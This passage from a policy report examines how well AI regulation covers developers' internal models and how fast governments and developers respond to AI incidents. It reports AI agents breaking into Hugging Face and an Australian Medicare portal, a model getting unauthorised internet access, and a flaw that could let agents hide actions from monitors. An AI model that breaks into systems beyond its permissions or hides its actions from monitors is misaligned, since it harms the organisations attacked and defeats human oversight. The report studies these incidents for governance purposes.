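Officials have the same problem as the public unless a law gives them more information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main American and European AI rules as they stood in January 2026. It contrasts these rules, which rely mostly on reports written by the developers themselves, with those for nuclear power, under which American inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

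California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act go furthest on internal use. Both require the largest developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to provide confidential summaries of those assessments every quarter. The table compares the two laws with the European rules and a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025.

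| Rule | What officials receive about internal models | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | No independent check; no register of the developers it covers |
| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | No independent check; no protection for whistleblowers; covers only models with a link to New York |
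| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level description of the developer's safety procedures; reports of serious incidents | Developers owe detailed reports on a model only when they put it on the market |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask | Officials must know whom to ask; no penalty unless the developer releases the model |

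Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing or how far the developer relies on the results. It might not cover a model that the developer is only testing, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

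The summaries also leave out the underlying test results, so officials have to trust the developer's description. Whistleblowers could correct a misleading summary, and SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but it may not protect an engineer whose job is something else and who notices a problem. Reporting deadlines don't help until the developer notices an incident. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack one day after linking it to its own agents, well within either state's deadline, but the attack had started ten days earlier.

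European law may in principle cover a company's internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper point out that the AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, and they don't think its exemption for scientific research covers a company using AI to develop commercial models. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not apply to a model that a developer uses only outside the EU, which would exclude much of the research at American companies.

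Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem, which is clearest in the proposed federal law. Officials could demand a model's code and weights, but only if they already knew the model existed. A developer could use a very capable model internally for years without giving officials any reason to ask. New York's register partly solves this by identifying the developers, but it doesn't list their internal models.

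A fixed reporting schedule works less well as research speeds up. A quarterly summary covers one round of improvement if each round takes three months, but about 90 if the developer updates its model's weights every day, as the fictional company in *AI 2027* does. The laws largely let the developer decide when a change is big enough to need a new disclosure, and many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them needing to be disclosed. If developers reported their generation times, as Ord proposes, officials would at least know how much could have changed since the last summary.

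### Promises, invitations and proposals

Much of the best evidence about internal research reaches outsiders because a developer chooses to share it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report on its investigation. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000.

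METR says its investigators worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

Compulsory disclosure also has drawbacks. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had worked in government and found companies willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could put lawyers in charge of what companies reveal, and the required measures could go out of date. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give governments detailed information in private and the public a more general version. They also raise the option of governments using intelligence agencies to learn about foreign developers outside their jurisdiction.

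The measures they consider worth collecting include:

- how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best released one
- how large and difficult the tasks are that staff hand over to AI
- how often people review or correct the results
- how much experimental compute goes to experiments that AI systems designed

The first measure would show most directly what the public can't see. The others would show how much of the research AI is doing, but they may give little warning, because a developer can only measure its use of AI after that use starts. Toner and colleagues also doubt that such data would settle whether an explosion is coming. People who expect one and people who expect a plateau can both explain the same early figures.

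Stix and colleagues propose acting earlier, before a developer uses a highly advanced model internally. The developer would first test whether the model secretly pursues goals of its own, and would give selected staff and government agencies a written account of its abilities and safeguards. A dedicated board would oversee decisions about internal use. At OpenAI, a board with access to the reports from May and June might have recognised the danger in the agents' messages. But OpenAI's tests had failed to predict how its long-running model would behave, so a written account based on them would have been wrong.

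Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, but they were split on fixed red lines that would trigger a strong response. One objected that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. It published its own limited study of the attack 37 days after OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. If AI research were running at ten times its normal pace, it would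 make about a year of progress in 37 days.

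## Whether governments and developers could respond in time

METR's 37 days are one measurement of how quickly people respond when AI does something alarming. The fourth view, that AI could move faster than people can correct what goes wrong, depends on such intervals. Response time can be broken down as

R = t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act

A response comes in time if R is shorter than W, the time between the first sign of a problem and the point after which the response no longer works. Nobody has observed W for an intelligence explosion, but there were several examples of R for smaller problems in 2026. The stages of a response can overlap, since an engineer can switch a system off before understanding what it did, but in the best-documented case they mostly happened one after another.

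### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

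Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after looking back over billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours after that, on a Friday afternoon, began checking the claim on the Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email arrived, 92 days after the break-in.

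OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Much of the delay turned out to be easy to remove. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for forbidden contact with the internet. This let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI has also promised to notify victims before it fully understands an incident.

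The faster figure holds only if the monitoring works. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Monitoring also takes computing power. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips to have its models search old records for incidents. If agents did ten times as much work, the models would have roughly ten times as much to search.

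### The intervals so far

OpenAI moved faster when it only had to stop its own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July, ten days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the attack forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* puts that pause at a little over two weeks. Altman may have been describing an earlier pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest planned run to 28 August, although The Indian Express still described that run as on hold in mid-September.

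The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. OpenAI then used agents to test whether they could break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The public learned of the resumption on 23 October. The Associated Press instead tied the wider pause to incidents over the summer. If that is right, OpenAI took much longer to act than the September dates suggest.

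It is harder to tell how quickly Anthropic responded. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

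The table compares these intervals with those for two laws and an older case in which a regulator used existing powers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a fault exposed some ChatGPT users' information. The last column uses three of Davidson's modelled explosions, which take five months without retraining and ten or sixteen months with it.

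| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Modelled explosions it fits into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Commission can enforce them, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | None |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | Law takes effect, January 2026 | Just under 12 months | 16 months |
| Anthropic discloses break-ins | First tests affected, April 2026 | Disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months | All three |
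| Australian leaders learn of the Medicare breach | Break-in, 19 June | 19 September | 92 days | All three |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Link to the attack, 20 July | Training paused by 30 July; largest run restarted 28 August, by OpenAI's account | Up to 10 days to act, 39 to restart | All three |
| Italy's order to OpenAI | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | Order, 30 March 2023 | 10 days | All three |
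| OpenAI's September pause | Incident, 20 September | Wider pause by 25 September; training resumed 1 October | Up to 5 days to act, 11 to resume | All three |
| OpenAI warns New South Wales | Later hack | Notification | Within 48 hours | All three |

The European figure overstates the delay somewhat, because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The delay is still three years and eight months if counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. California's figure understates the delay, since the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The other incidents caused little damage, and people might have moved faster if more had been at stake. They were also fairly simple to understand once someone had looked. A company trying to tell whether its AI research is accelerating dangerously would have no single break-in to investigate.

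### What fits into months, and what fits into days

California's law would arrive too late for a five-month explosion but in time for a sixteen-month one, and retraining accounts for most of that difference in length in Davidson's spreadsheets. A developer could pause, or a government could issue an order under existing powers or carry out an emergency inspection, within any of the three explosions. A law on the European timetable would take longer than all of them, so it would help only if legislators finished it before the explosion started.

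However, the time available to respond is shorter than the whole explosion. In Davidson's sixteen-month case, the AI improves slowly at first, so a 92-day response that starts at the beginning has less progress to catch up with than one that starts on day 100. Acting early would do the most good, but the early days would be spent noticing the problem, which was the longest stage in the Medicare case.

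In the classical picture, a takeoff lasts hours or days, and almost nothing in the table could be done in that time. A weekend takeoff would have started and finished after Services Australia read OpenAI's email but before it began to check it. That leaves responses arranged beforehand, such as software that halts a run automatically, or on-call staff with the authority and instructions to stop one. The staff would still have to recognise the warning sign, which OpenAI's on-call staff did not do in June.

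### The case that time is the scarce resource

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement treats the problem almost entirely as a shortage of time. It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole do not yet exist. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they did not ask for a pause. In this report's terms, they wanted to shorten t_act in advance, so that a later decision to slow down could take effect quickly.

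Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. California's law, the faster of the two in the table, took about 12 months, the upper end of his range.

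He proposed that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models, in three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and by 30 November, eleven weeks later, it had begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators should mainly shorten the time it takes to notice and understand an incident, since they would not have to wait for a developer to invite them in afterward.

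Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers could now put extra time to use, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts.

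There are obvious reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic's call in June for an option to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up, but concluded that the company's leaders seemed sincere. People without Anthropic's commercial interest have reached similar conclusions about slowing down. Even the lead sponsors of three recent state AI laws wrote, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts by the companies to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe.

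*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a white paper by Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist. They warn that a year's worth of advances could arrive in weeks, though they consider this far from certain and list time-consuming training runs among the things that could prevent it. They also want governments to have ways to pause some AI work, because once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

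In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress took up such a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did, the law would take effect around the end of that year. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Both think time is short, but they disagree about how long the safety work will take, and no one has a good way to measure that.

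### Refusals to slow down

President Trump rejected a slowdown. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The American objection has some merit even if one accepts Amodei's views, because he also opposes letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If only one side slowed down, safety researchers would have more time, but that side would lose some of the lead that lets it slow down without being overtaken.

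The White House did take steps that could shorten response times. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, though it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. A government can work to shorten R even if it refuses to lengthen W. Quicker warnings would be useful even to people who don't expect an explosion.

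Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's decision to hold back a model. OpenAI's pauses partly support him. The employees' statement stressed the pressure on each company not to slow down alone, yet OpenAI stopped alone twice. But neither pause of its current training lasted three weeks, far short of a year or two. Delaying a launch also doesn't stop a developer from using the model in its own research, where an explosion would begin.

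### Whether a crisis would speed things up

Governments may act faster in an emergency than their ordinary legislation suggests. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and 18 days later the United States enacted a law authorising $700 billion to rescue the financial system. At that speed, Congress could pass several emergency laws on AI during a five-month intelligence explosion.

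However, the 18 days began when nearly everyone already agreed there was a crisis. Credit markets had begun to seize up in August 2007, almost 14 months before the law. Even after Lehman's collapse, the House of Representatives voted the rescue down on 29 September and passed it only after share prices plunged. The bailout also relied on a treasury and a central bank that already knew how to buy assets and lend money. Governments have no comparable institutions for slowing AI research across companies and countries. Dawn Song, a Meta research executive who signed the employees' statement, argues that such capabilities "cannot be reliably built during a crisis", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

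An AI emergency might also lack an event as obvious as a bank's collapse. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Australia's government did respond to its own case, setting up a taskforce and ordering a rapid review of its systems. According to Information Age, the government now has more reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law. It would do so in 2027, at least six months after the agent entered the portal.
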